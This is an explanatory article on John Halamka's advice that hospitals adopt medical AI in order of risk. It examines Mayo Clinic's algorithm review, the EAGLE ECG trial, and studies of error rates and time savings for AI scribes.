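# John Halamka on adopting medical AI in order of risk, from administrative work to clinical decisions

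## Who is John Halamka, and what does he advise hospitals to do first?

John Halamka is an emergency physician and the president of Mayo Clinic Platform. This unit of the Mayo Clinic hospital system gives software developers access to de-identified patient data and helps hospitals adopt artificial intelligence (AI). Halamka advises hospitals to adopt AI in order of risk. They should begin with uses where errors do little harm, such as drafting notes, and ask for more evidence and closer human oversight as the possible harm to patients grows. He has given this advice mostly in interviews and short columns, so his wording varies.

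### Career and interests

Halamka trained in emergency medicine at the University of California, Los Angeles. He then spent 20 years as chief information officer at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, running the hospital's computer systems, and joined Mayo in 2020 to head the Platform, as the cardiologist Eric Topol said when introducing him on a podcast. He also saw patients while in Boston, according to *John D. Halamka*, a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health faculty biography that predates his move to Mayo.

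He also chairs the board of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which drafts common standards for testing and governing medical AI. Its director of strategy and policy, Lucy Orr-Ewing (2025), described it in a slide presentation as an "industry-led, public-private partnership" with 5,000 members. Halamka still held both posts in May 2026, when the health policy specialist Chip Kahn interviewed him for *What AI Can Do* (2026), a podcast episode from the American health policy organisation KFF. CHAI has reported no change of chair in its news announcements through October 2026.

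Halamka has a stake in how quickly hospitals adopt AI. Mayo Clinic Platform builds tools, vets other companies' tools, and distributes the ones it approves. He told Kahn that Mayo's roughly 50 affiliates around the world, typically community hospitals, want its help choosing AI, and that Mayo recommends products to them once those products have been "qualified". Companies can advertise this status, as PGxAI did in August 2026 when it announced that its prescribing software had become a "Qualified Solution" on the Platform, according to Jasmine Pennic's *PGxAI Announces Andromeda Precision Prescribing Platform Is Qualified on Mayo Clinic Platform* (2026). The Platform's start-up programme has supported more than 130 companies since 2022, and now offers some of them several years of access to millions of de-identified patient records, according to HIT Consultant's *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate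 Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups* (2026).

Gianrico Farrugia, Mayo's chief executive, gave Halamka the performance target of having "touched the lives of 4 billion people" by 2030 through the spread of qualified algorithms. An undated speaker biography from the American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO), *John Halamka, MD, MS*, puts the Platform's reach at more than 54 million people, so meeting the target would require roughly seventyfold growth. *Mayo Clinic taps AI, strategy leader as CEO* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Matthew Callstrom, who leads Mayo's strategy department and its generative AI programme, will succeed Farrugia on 1 January 2027. It is unclear whether Callstrom will keep the target.

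It is debatable how much this should affect a reading of the advice. A supplier who tells hospitals to go slowly with the riskiest products appears to be arguing against a sale. But the advice also suits the Platform. A hospital that starts with a low-risk tool has begun adopting AI, and once it wants better evidence for the next tool, it needs patient data to test on and someone to vet the product. The Platform supplies both, and Halamka, its president, chairs the coalition that drafts the testing standards.

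### The kinds of AI he has in mind

Predictive AI estimates a defined outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, so a hospital can check its answers against what happened. In a February 2025 talk at ViVE, a digital health conference, Halamka described one example, Mayo's algorithm for finding pancreatic cancer on scans (Southwick, 2025, *Mayo Clinic's John Halamka*). He said it detects the cancer, on average, two years before any radiologist can see it. He considers such software comparatively easy to judge because "it's math" and a hospital can test it.

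Generative AI produces new text or other content. A hospital might use it to summarise a long patient record before an appointment. It is harder to test because it may answer the same question differently each time, so a good answer today doesn't guarantee a good one tomorrow. Halamka told Kahn that every answer would need its own accuracy score. At ViVE he said that no generative AI was free of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

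An AI agent uses a generative model's output to take actions, such as sending messages or placing orders. Halamka said in May 2026 that he did not think Mayo had a single case of AI running without a human nearby, though he allowed that somebody might find one in the supply chain "that orders Band Aids". Such an agent would be among the least risky. He worries about other agents partly because of security. He relayed a warning from security chiefs at the largest cloud companies that an intruder who seized control of a company's agents could shut the company down in seconds.

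Two more terms describe what hospital software does, regardless of the technique it uses. An AI scribe, also called ambient documentation, listens to a clinical conversation and drafts the note. Mayo uses one for inpatient nursing in Arizona and Florida. Clinical decision support gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The Platform launched its own clinical decision support product commercially in November 2026. Fred Pennic (2026) reported in *Mayo Clinic Platform Unveils EHR-Integrated Clinical Decision Support Engine Across 35+ Subspecialties* that clinicians can question a chat tool covering more than 35 specialties without leaving the electronic health record. The chat tool runs on a large language model, which is a generative system, and cites medical literature in its replies. The product also includes 22 calculators for risk and diagnosis.

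Mayo's clinicians can use the product, and so can outside organisations in the Platform's programmes for healthcare providers. Vaidya and Hughes (2026) wrote in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* that the product is meant to bring together a patient's information and the relevant evidence during the consultation. So Halamka's organisation already supplies software for clinical decisions, the last stage in the order he recommends and the one where he asks hospitals to be most demanding.

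### The advice in his own words

At ViVE, Halamka summed up Mayo's approach to developing new tools as "Think big, start small, move fast." In the same talk, he said AI scribes were imperfect but would solve many business problems, and that the risk if one went bad was "pretty small."

His question is about how much harm an error would do, not how often errors occur. A scribe can make a fair number of mistakes and still pass if each one does little harm, while a tool that is rarely wrong may fail if one of its mistakes could kill someone. Mayo now asks a version of this question about every algorithm and uses the answer to assign it one of six risk levels. However, asking about a single faulty note doesn't reveal the total harm when a hospital uses a scribe at every visit, because small harms add up over a very large number of notes.

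In his plainest statement of where to begin, Halamka urges caution over first projects: "Go with lower risk, try the technology, see where it works and not." Mayo Clinic Platform quotes him in *Advice for aspiring AI leaders*, an undated two-line notice, without giving the source. The quote may come from MIT Sloan Management Review's *Four Tips for Staying Ahead of AI Disruption*, a five-minute video interview by the magazine's editor in chief, Abbie Lundberg. The first topic listed for that video is choosing low-risk uses. It may also come from the second part of the interview, *AI Leadership Challenges*, which covers the balance between innovation and caution. Both are guesses, because the magazine's written introductions do not contain the sentence. If either is right, Halamka was talking to managers in every industry, and "lower risk" may have meant risk to a business as much as risk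 to a patient.

In October 2025, Halamka advised hospitals to match an AI's autonomy to the risk of the work it does, according to healthsystemCIO's *Mayo's Halamka Advises Matching Degree of AI Autonomy to Workflow Risk Profile* (2025), a podcast episode for hospital technology chiefs.

Low risk is not enough reason to choose a first project, since many harmless tools are not useful. At ViVE, Halamka told hospitals to start from "the business problems I have today" and ask how technology could help solve them sooner. He expected academic medical centres, community hospitals and federally funded clinics to have different needs and to adopt AI at different rates. He also warned Kahn that a hospital will only "go bankrupt quicker" if it builds an excellent system that nobody reimburses, because American insurers pay for only some services and payment varies by region.

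### Why paperwork comes first

Documentation fits both halves of the advice because hospitals badly want relief from it and Halamka thinks a mistake in it does little harm. He traces the burden to federal policy that he helped carry out. In 2009 he chaired the Healthcare Information Technology Standards Panel, and he says he went from agency to agency asking what each one wanted. The Food and Drug Administration wanted doctors to record every device in a patient's body at every visit, to monitor safety and manage recalls. The agency that runs Medicare wanted data for 40 quality measures. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wanted information on infections and on trends in violence. Each request was hard to argue with, but he told Kahn that together they left doctors and nurses with 140 data elements to enter during an 11-minute visit.

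Halamka gave no breakdown of his figure of 140, or of his estimate that nurses spend approximately 50% of their day at a keyboard, which he hopes AI scribes will reduce to 5%. Both numbers are best read as rough estimates based on long experience. They are also why he sees so much to gain from software that plays no part in treatment decisions. If nurses spend half their shift typing, even a mediocre scribe could free more time for patients than an excellent diagnostic tool that a few specialists use.

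The scribe addresses the problem by taking the data from conversation that would happen anyway. A doctor asks how the patient is sleeping, whether their weight has changed and how the family is. The software fills in the corresponding fields, and the clinician edits the result or signs it off. Halamka compares this with an experiment at Beth Israel that showed doctors the patient's chart on the lenses of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in display. Patients were pleased that the doctor had looked at them the whole time, though Halamka admits that the doctor was reading the chart.

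Halamka's accounts of Mayo's progress do not quite match. At ViVE in February 2025, he said that the nursing tool in Arizona and Florida did "100% of the nursing charting" without the nurse touching a keyboard. Fifteen months later, he described a shift without a keyboard as the goal of Mayo's chief nursing officer. Both statements may be true, since charting is only part of what nurses type, but a hospital buying such a tool would be safer basing its expectations on the later one.

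Halamka's interest in saving time stems from an expected shortage of staff. He argues that industrialised countries have low birth rates and long-lived populations, that people spend many of their last years in poor health, and that these countries will not train enough doctors and nurses to look after everyone. "We have to use AI," he said at ViVE. In his view, hospitals have no real option of avoiding AI, so he advises caution about the order in which they adopt it. He sees disadvantages in waiting, and low-risk uses are attractive partly because hospitals can begin them now.

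Halamka's case for starting with paperwork still depends on the claim that the risk is small. He grants that AI-written notes are imperfect, and he relies on the "human nearby" who looks at everything before signing to catch the software's errors.

### What starting small means

Halamka illustrated starting small with Mayo's move to treat acutely ill patients at home instead of in a hospital bed. In a conference talk, he said Mayo began with one patient in 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic emerged. Staff followed that patient and family from start to finish and studied what had gone well and what had not. They moved to 10 patients, then to 100, and by his count the total had reached about 50,000 by February 2025. In his assessment, outcomes were the same or better, costs were lower and patients were more satisfied. He added that Mayo moved fast "only after we studied the impact".

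The example concerns scale, which is separate from ranking uses by risk. People who would otherwise be in a hospital bed are ill enough to come to serious harm at home, so the programme was not a low-risk place to begin. Mayo limited the danger by limiting the number of patients exposed to it. A scribe, by contrast, can be used with many patients early on because each error supposedly does so little damage that a hospital can accept it. A hospital following Halamka has to decide both which use to try and how many patients to try it on, and being cautious about one does not settle the other.

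Small trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose a new practice seriously harms one patient in 1,000. There is only about a one in ten chance of seeing even one such case among the first 100 patients, so a hospital could study them carefully, find nothing wrong, and expand. At 50,000 patients, the practice would have harmed about 50 people. Halamka's account of hospital-at-home care goes from 100 patients to 50,000 without describing the stages between, when a harm this rare would first have become visible. He does tell hospitals to keep monitoring a tool after they deploy it "to discover where it breaks", as drug regulators monitor a medicine after approval.

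## How does he decide which uses are low-risk, and what evidence do the others need?

Halamka judges a use by what would happen to the patient if the software were wrong. Mayo considers this in its review of every algorithm, which Halamka described to Kahn in the KFF interview of May 2026. Each algorithm gets a data card and a model card, then a risk rank, and then approval for use. He said the process takes a week or two.

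### The review, step by step

A data card summarises the patients whose data was used to develop an algorithm. Halamka gave a hypothetical example in which Mayo trains an algorithm on 10 million patients in Minnesota, many of them of Scandinavian descent, and a hospital in rural Georgia wants to use it. Nobody knows yet whether it will work there, but the card lets the hospital see how much its own patients differ from those in Minnesota.

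A model card summarises how the algorithm performs, including in patients of different ages, sexes, ethnic groups and postcodes. Halamka illustrated how performance can differ between patient groups with an example from about 20 years ago. Microsoft moved algorithms developed at MedStar, a Washington hospital group whose patients typically had insurance, to a clinic six blocks away that mostly treated people on Medicaid, the public insurance for those on low incomes. He said the algorithms did not work there at all and suggested that diet or missed medication might explain it, but gave no data.

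Halamka, Paul Cerrato and Sonya Makhni compare the model card to a food label in *How Do You Construct a Safe, Effective Algorithm?* Cerrato is a research analyst at Mayo Clinic Platform, and Makhni is one of its medical directors. Their column also describes the Platform's tool for testing algorithms on the records of more than 10 million patients. The tool reports sensitivity (the share of sick patients the algorithm catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears), and checks for bias between groups.

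Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not replace this work. Halamka and Cerrato (2025) argue in *Finding the Best AI Algorithms* that safe use takes more than regulation. Some products also have very little evidence behind them. The column with Makhni cites an analysis that found 79 digital therapeutics (software that treats a condition) among more than 13,000 medical apps. Only 52 of the 79 had at least one study showing that they worked.

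The cards describe an algorithm's accuracy, and the next step, qualification, deals with the consequences if it is wrong. Halamka imagined an algorithm that tells Kahn to eat more vegetables and walk 10,000 steps a day. If it is wrong, the harm is "probably zero". He then imagined one that injects insulin automatically. If that is wrong, the patient's blood sugar could fall far enough to cause a coma. Most hospital software falls somewhere between these two extremes.

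### Six ranks with no public definition

Mayo does not appear to have published what separates one of its six ranks from the next, or what evidence each rank requires, so other hospitals can ask Halamka's question but can't apply his scale. Mayo Clinic Platform's page for developers, *Solutions Studio*, calls the qualification process "proprietary" and lists risk stratification as one part of it. The Platform's *Selecting solutions* outlines who reviews a product and what they look at, but doesn't mention ranks. According to Fox, in *Thinking through the safe use of AI*, Makhni said in 2024 that the Platform had developed its own risk classification system, but she did not describe the levels.

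Mayo has been more open about its software review board, which it set up in 2022 to decide whether a tool counts as a medical device and what safeguards it needs. Loufek, Vidal and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Internal Accountability Into Health Care Institutions*, report that most tools built at Mayo take a fast track, in which the team spends a few hours gathering evidence and regulatory experts spend 30 minutes on it. A full review takes about two weeks, which fits Halamka's estimate. The board looks more closely at software that names a single disease, because clinicians may accept the answer with too little scrutiny, and at software for urgent decisions, because clinicians have little time to think of alternatives. Loufek and colleagues do not mention six ranks, so the board may use a different scale.

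A two-week review leaves time to read test results but not to run a trial, so it can only be as good as the evidence available when the product arrives.

Other bodies have published their scales. The Coalition for Health AI, which Halamka chairs, set out four levels in its *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024). A licensed clinician rates how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output shapes the decision. Software that only informs the care of a non-serious condition is level I, and software that diagnoses or treats a critical one is level IV. In Europe, *CORE-MD clinical risk score for regulatory evaluation of artificial intelligence-based medical device*, by Rademakers, Biasin and colleagues (2025), proposed a risk score for regulators. Halamka told Kahn that the coalition exists partly so that hospitals can share a standard "qualification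 schema" instead of inventing their own, but Mayo's six-rank scale doesn't help with that because it is private.

### Why "administrative" does not mean "low-risk"

Halamka's advice to start with low-risk uses does not mean adopting administrative tools before clinical ones. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Solutions Catalog* labels every qualified product either "Clinical" or "Administrative" but does not rank them by risk. The AI scribe, Halamka's usual example of a low-risk tool, is under "Clinical". Software that pursues medical debts, schedules operating theatres or fills nursing shifts is under "Administrative", although a mistake in filling shifts could leave a ward short of nurses. A hospital that started with the administrative list would miss the scribe and might adopt a riskier tool.

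Mayo also states in the catalogue that it does not warrant the accuracy or performance of other companies' products, including qualified ones, so a buyer still needs to check them.

Halamka counts some diagnostic software as low-risk, not only paperwork. At ViVE in February 2025, he said predictive tools that prompt a clinician to consider a diagnosis were "fairly low risk", while generative uses were "harder", as Southwick reported. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians published in August 2026, nearly reverses that order. It puts diagnostic suggestions in a yellow zone, where hospitals should validate the tool locally and require human review. It puts chart summaries that a clinician checks, which generative AI typically writes, in the green zone with ordinary oversight.

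### Three judgements inside one rank

Both orders are defensible, because "risk" here covers several things: how much harm a wrong output would do, whether anyone can measure how often the output is wrong, and whether a person acts on the output or the software acts by itself. A missed or mistaken diagnosis can be very harmful, so Halamka's "fairly low risk" rating must be based on the other two factors. Hospitals can test a predictive tool, and a clinician decides what to do with its suggestion.

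Other writers combine these factors differently. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) would concentrate monitoring on devices whose output is unpredictable and could also do meaningful harm. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (2026) bases risk on harm, the clinician's role, and whether anyone can reverse the decision, rather than on the technology. Reversibility is a useful addition to Halamka's question because it separates advice to eat vegetables, which Kahn can stop following, from an insulin dose, which nobody can take back.

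Halamka has given his own view of the scribe and automatic insulin. The table applies the same three tests to those and two other uses.

| Use | Harm if wrong | Can a hospital measure its accuracy? | Does a person act on the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Usually small, but larger if a wrong drug or dose enters the record | Partly, by comparing notes with recordings | Yes, a clinician edits and signs the note |
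| ECG algorithm that flags a weak heart | Moderate: a missed case or an unnecessary scan | Yes, by comparing its results with heart scans | Yes, a clinician decides whether to order a scan |
| Diagnostic chatbot | Possibly severe | With difficulty, since the answer can change each time | Yes, but that person may be a patient who cannot check it |
| Automatic insulin pump | Severe and fast | Yes, by measuring blood sugar | No |

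The chatbot and the pump are both dangerous, but for nearly opposite reasons. Nobody will be there to stop the pump from giving a bad dose, so it matters that engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone wears it and can cap the dose. A chatbot leaves the decision to a person, but that is little protection if the person can't tell a good answer from a bad one. A single rank would hide this difference, and the two products need different evidence.

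One of Halamka's relatives asked him about having a vaginal birth after a caesarean, with the baby in the breech position. Halamka and Cerrato write in *Are We Deploying AI Algorithms Without Appropriate Oversight?* that he compared similar past cases, without AI, and found five times the risk of death or serious illness for the baby. A chatbot told her that the real problem was American doctors' lack of training in breech delivery, and that the right doctor would markedly reduce the risk. She found such a doctor and had a uterine rupture. She and the baby recovered after a very large blood transfusion. This one case doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the outcome, but she acted on an answer that nobody had checked.

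### Monitoring after deployment

Halamka recommends monitoring medical AI the way drugs are monitored, for benefits as well as harms. Two of his examples from Mayo went wrong in different ways, and both show why hospitals need this monitoring.

A cardiology model that predicts illness and death from heart disease works very well for patients with a body mass index below 31 and less well above 35. Halamka would keep the model but use it only for patients below 31, much as a drug label rules out certain patients. Makhni gave Fox the same advice about biased algorithms in general. Careful testing can find this kind of fault before release if someone reports the results for heavier patients separately. Under this restriction, though, heavier patients get no help from the tool.

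No test before deployment could have prevented Mayo's telemedicine model from failing. In January 2020 Mayo set out to predict who would benefit from remote care, using data from the roughly 3% of patients who were then asking for it. Mayo deployed the model in March, as COVID-19 arrived, and the share soon reached 93%. The model had been built on a small and unusual group and was now, in Halamka's words, "completely useless". Specialists call it data drift when the patients change but the algorithm stays the same. Detecting it requires continuing to compare the model's predictions with results after deployment.

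Someone has to be responsible for monitoring each model. Mayo has more than 500 AI models in various stages of deployment, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 lessons from Mayo Clinic's more than 500 AI models*. Richard Gray, who runs Mayo's Arizona operations, said a central team helps decide who will be responsible for each model and how its performance will be tracked. Tracking performance is fairly simple for predictive tools, but there is no equivalent method yet for generative tools. Halamka suggests scoring each answer by checking it against a database of the world's medical literature, but he told Kahn that nobody had built this.

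### EAGLE: what a trial of a clinical algorithm can show

Mayo has also tested one of its clinical algorithms in a large randomised trial called EAGLE. The algorithm looks for low ejection fraction, which means the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, readily diagnoses the condition but is slow and costly. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is quick and cheap, as Mayo Clinic News Network's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* explains. Mayo hoped that AI could use ECGs to identify the people who needed an echocardiogram.

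Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, randomly divided 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals into two groups. The 181 clinicians in one group could see the algorithm's results, while the 177 in the other gave their usual care. The trial covered 22,641 adults who had no history of heart failure and were having an ECG anyway. When the algorithm flagged a patient, the clinician received an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for refusing received more emails, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

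Within 90 days, clinicians with the algorithm newly diagnosed low ejection fraction (50% or less) in 2.1% of their patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, or about five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The odds ratio was 1.32, with a confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.61, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Among the 6% of patients whom the algorithm flagged, the rates were 19.5% with the algorithm and 14.5% under usual care.

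The gain seems to have come from scanning more of the flagged patients. Clinicians who saw the alerts scanned 49.6% of them, compared with 38.1% for clinicians who did not know which patients the algorithm had flagged. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* uses a stricter threshold of 40%, by which about 22% of the scans of flagged patients found a weak heart in both groups. Even with repeated emails, clinicians who saw the alerts did not scan half of their flagged patients.

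EAGLE measured diagnosis. Neither it nor a later trial in hospital wards was designed to show that patients did better, according to an August 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. A benefit is plausible, because other trials show that treating low ejection fraction slows the disease. All of EAGLE's sites were in Minnesota and Wisconsin, according to Xtalks' *How a New AI Algorithm Could Help in the Early Detection*, so Halamka's question about rural Georgia remains open. Mayo also had a commercial interest because it had licensed the algorithm to a company called Anumana, as Medical Xpress (2021) reported.

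Halamka's account of this research does not match the paper. He told Kahn that "the Mayo Eagle and Beagle study" took 125,000 ECGs from consumer devices and let primary care doctors decide whom to refer to a cardiologist. He said patients who needed a referral got it 30% faster, many others did not need one, and the doctors enjoyed their work more. EAGLE used ECGs that clinics recorded in routine care, not ones from consumer devices. Its main result was about 30% more diagnoses, not faster referrals, and its abstract does not mention job satisfaction.

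He was probably merging it with a smartwatch study. Halamka co-wrote *Prospective evaluation of smartwatch-enabled detection of left ventricular dysfunction* (Attia, Harmon and colleagues, 2022), which used 125,610 ECGs collected from 2,454 patients' watches. The researchers checked the algorithm against echocardiograms in 421 people, 16 of whom had a weak heart. It found 13 of the 16, with a specificity of 81.3%, according to the Heart Rhythm Society. At that rate it would also have flagged about 76 people whose heart function was above the threshold. The study tested detection and did not randomise doctors or track referrals.

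The mix-up matters because Halamka described a riskier use than the one EAGLE tested. The same algorithm can rank as more or less risky depending on what the doctor does with a negative result. In EAGLE, the algorithm prompted extra scans, and a patient it missed still got the usual care. If a doctor relies on it to decide that someone does not need a cardiologist, a missed patient loses a check they would otherwise have had. The smartwatch algorithm missed three of 16 weak hearts. There is no sign that doctors in EAGLE used the algorithm to rule patients out, since the published figures imply that about 17% of unflagged patients in each group had a scan.

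### The cost of waiting

The main objection to Halamka's advice is that trials take time, and patients fall ill while hospitals wait for results. He makes much of the case for this objection himself. Besides warning that rich countries will run short of doctors and nurses, he told Kahn that a patient may already wait six weeks for an echocardiogram because there are too few technicians. He also thinks people hold AI to an unfair standard. If an algorithm is better than the doctor at telling sick patients from healthy ones, he expects patients to prefer it, even if it is imperfect.

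At ViVE he asked whether people who live where there are no doctors would rather have an imperfect algorithm or nothing. In the same session, an interviewer asked whether failing to use AI could one day be malpractice, and he said "absolutely." He reasoned that malpractice means departing from the standard of care, and that AI will soon be part of that standard. This is a good prediction of legal risk but a weak reason to adopt AI quickly, because a tool that enough hospitals adopt early may become the standard before anyone has shown that it helps.

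Halamka's chief executive, Farrugia, goes further, saying that the risk of going too slowly is "far greater" than that of going too fast. The physician and author Robert Wachter quoted the remark in a conference talk, according to The Hospitalist. As quoted, it doesn't distinguish low-risk uses, such as a scribe, from high-risk ones, such as an insulin pump.

Ranking by risk answers the objection well for low-risk uses. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (2025) recommends putting low-risk AI into use immediately, reviewing it later for harms, and keeping the slower checks for riskier systems. Hospitals that do this can adopt AI scribes with little delay.

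Halamka asks what happens if the algorithm is wrong, but for higher-risk uses a hospital also needs to know what happens to patients who go without it. Two tools could have the same risk ranking even though one replaces a method that already works and the other finds a cancer that doctors would otherwise miss for two years. The case for an early trial is much stronger for the second. Such a trial need not keep the tool from everyone. In EAGLE, half the teams had the algorithm while the other half provided the comparison needed to test it. If the trial's estimate is right, going without the algorithm led the usual-care group to miss about 55 diagnoses in 90 days.

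Places without doctors are the hardest case. Delaying AI does the most harm there, because the alternative may be no care at all. But Halamka calls many tools low-risk assuming that a clinician will catch their errors, and those places have no clinician to do so.

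## How does he keep clinicians in charge, and does their review catch errors?

When Halamka rates a use of AI as low-risk, he assumes a clinician is in the loop, meaning that a qualified person reviews the AI's output before it takes effect and stays responsible for the decision. With an AI scribe, the clinician edits or signs a finished draft. In imaging, where Mayo adopted AI early, the specialist still examines the scan. Halamka told Kahn in the KFF interview that the software there is a "smart consultant", pointing to a possible fracture that deserves a second look. His minimum for all of Mayo's AI is "a human nearby", which is a loose standard because a person can be nearby without checking anything.

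Mayo has a stricter rule for its most sensitive tools. In their 2026 column on oversight, Halamka and Cerrato write that staff may not use complex AI that could affect urgent or critical decisions without "proactive human review and decision-making by qualified clinical users". By then, an executive-led process had reviewed more than 100 clinical applications that year. It considered user training and fit with existing work as well as performance.

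The stricter rule does not seem to apply to a scribe drafting the note of a routine visit. The main protection there is the clinician's usual signature on the note.

### The nurse who refused

The same column describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An AI alert warned that a woman was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors often treat with intravenous fluids. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse, examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and he feared the fluid would build up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

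Halamka and Cerrato conclude that even sophisticated AI cannot match years of clinical experience. The story is Hart's own account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. But if he is right about the danger, the case is also a warning about relying on human review. A clinician had to act on the alert before the patient could get fluids, and the charge nurse was ready to do so. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The patient avoided the fluids because a second nurse disobeyed and a doctor happened to be within earshot. A hospital that wants to rely on review would have to give staff clear authority to overrule an alert and a faster way to reach a doctor.

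### How much scribes help

AI scribes are the main test of Halamka's claim that documentation is a safe place to start. They save time, but less than he hopes.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, JAMA, 2026), covered 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted a scribe. The researchers compared the change in adopters' working time with the change among colleagues who did not adopt one. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record (about 3%) and 16 fewer minutes on documentation (about 10%). They also saw roughly one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

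Clinicians at four of the five institutions chose whether to adopt, so the adopters may have differed from their colleagues in ways the analysis could not account for. Randomised evidence is mixed. Rotenstein and colleagues cite a trial of two products in which one cut documentation time by 9.5% and the other did not.

A 3% cut is far short of the 90% cut in keyboard time that Halamka hopes scribes will bring nurses. But the JAMA study covered outpatient doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, so it doesn't rule out such a gain on hospital wards.

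Clinicians report more relief than one would expect from the minutes saved. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) surveyed clinicians in six health systems before and after 30 days with a scribe. Among the 186 in the burnout analysis, the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. The mental load of writing notes fell from 7.1 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale.

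These numbers are encouraging, but the study design was weak. It had no comparison group, all participants were volunteers, and only 60% completed both surveys. Abridge, which makes the scribe, sent out most of the surveys and had staff among the authors, although independent researchers analysed the answers. Participants also reported spending about 11 fewer minutes per working day on notes after hours, but the computer logs in the JAMA study did not clearly show such a reduction.

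### What the drafts get wrong

*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (*Mayo Clinic Proceedings: Digital Health*, 2025) reports one of the more careful tests. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated clinic visits to five scribes, four commercial and one free, and graded each note against key facts that two clinical experts had listed for the visit. On average, 26.3% of those facts were missing or wrong. The rate ranged from about 17% to 23% for the commercial products and was 46% for the free one.

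Omissions made up 76% of the errors. About three errors per note could have caused moderate or severe harm. In the worst error, a doctor treating pneumonia with sepsis had planned immediate admission and a specific intravenous antibiotic. The free scribe wrote that admission would be considered, and that antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection.

Simulated visits let researchers compare products fairly, but they leave out the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to rate drafts from their own clinics. The 31 volunteers rated 356 notes and found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. Nineteen notes, or 5.3%, contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. If those notes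 were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts in the two-month pilot contained such an error.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to look for errors and then try to dismiss them. They found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Two doctors, one of them an author, checked samples and agreed with 32 of 33 confirmed findings. When the researchers varied how strictly the reviewers judged, the share of sampled notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing two vendors' error rates unless both vendors counted errors the same way.

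Some of the failures were strange. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven products and also found that omissions were the most common error. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) found the same with two products in simulated visits. Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up only 23% of errors, but differences in how the studies counted errors could explain the gap.

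AI notes should be compared with human notes, which also have gaps. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, told Shryock (2025) in *Are AI scribes safe?* that clinicians never documented about half of the problems patients raised aloud. But in the one large direct comparison, which tested 11 AI scribes and 18 human note takers on five standard cases, raters gave the AI notes lower scores (HealthDay, 2026).

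### From one wrong line to treatment

*AI and the Clinical Note*, a slide deck by the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany for a National Academies workshop in April 2026, describes a patient with serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The decision was to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus." The slides don't include the patient's outcome, so the rest of this example is hypothetical, though each step is ordinary.

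Suppose the doctor signs the note between appointments without noticing that it wrongly says to continue tacrolimus. If the doctor has cancelled the prescription, the record contradicts itself; if not, the pharmacy may keep supplying the drug. Weeks later, a colleague who has never met the patient reads the specialist's instruction to continue the drug and renews it.

Sorin (of Mayo) and Klang warn in *AI Scribe Safety* (2026) that a wrong dose can similarly pass from a note to the next medication list. An AI tool that summarises the record may then list tacrolimus as a current treatment. The emergency physician John Lee, in *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at the same workshop, called this "laundered history" because the summary presents the mistake as an established fact. By then several documents contain the same mistake, and the patient may be the only person who remembers the decision.

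Similar errors have occurred elsewhere. One draft in the Davis pilot wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the doctor gave the error the highest severity rating. Topaz described a scribe that recorded a drug as newly prescribed when the patient had stopped taking it.

Halamka called the risk from a faulty scribe "pretty small", and for most of what a scribe writes, he is right. Doctors in the Davis pilot rated 84% of the errors mild to moderate, and the least serious included an unnecessary remark about a patient's ability to use a computer. But an error about a drug, an allergy or the treatment plan can do as much harm as bad advice from a diagnostic tool, so scribes are low-risk only if someone catches those errors. None of these studies followed patients to see how often uncaught errors harmed them.

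### What Halamka now concedes

Halamka takes a more guarded view in *Is There an AI Scribe in Your Future?*, a 2026 column written with Cerrato. They cite the JAMA study and the burnout survey, and also report a British evaluation in which scribes eased mental load but put more errors into the record and produced notes that were too long.

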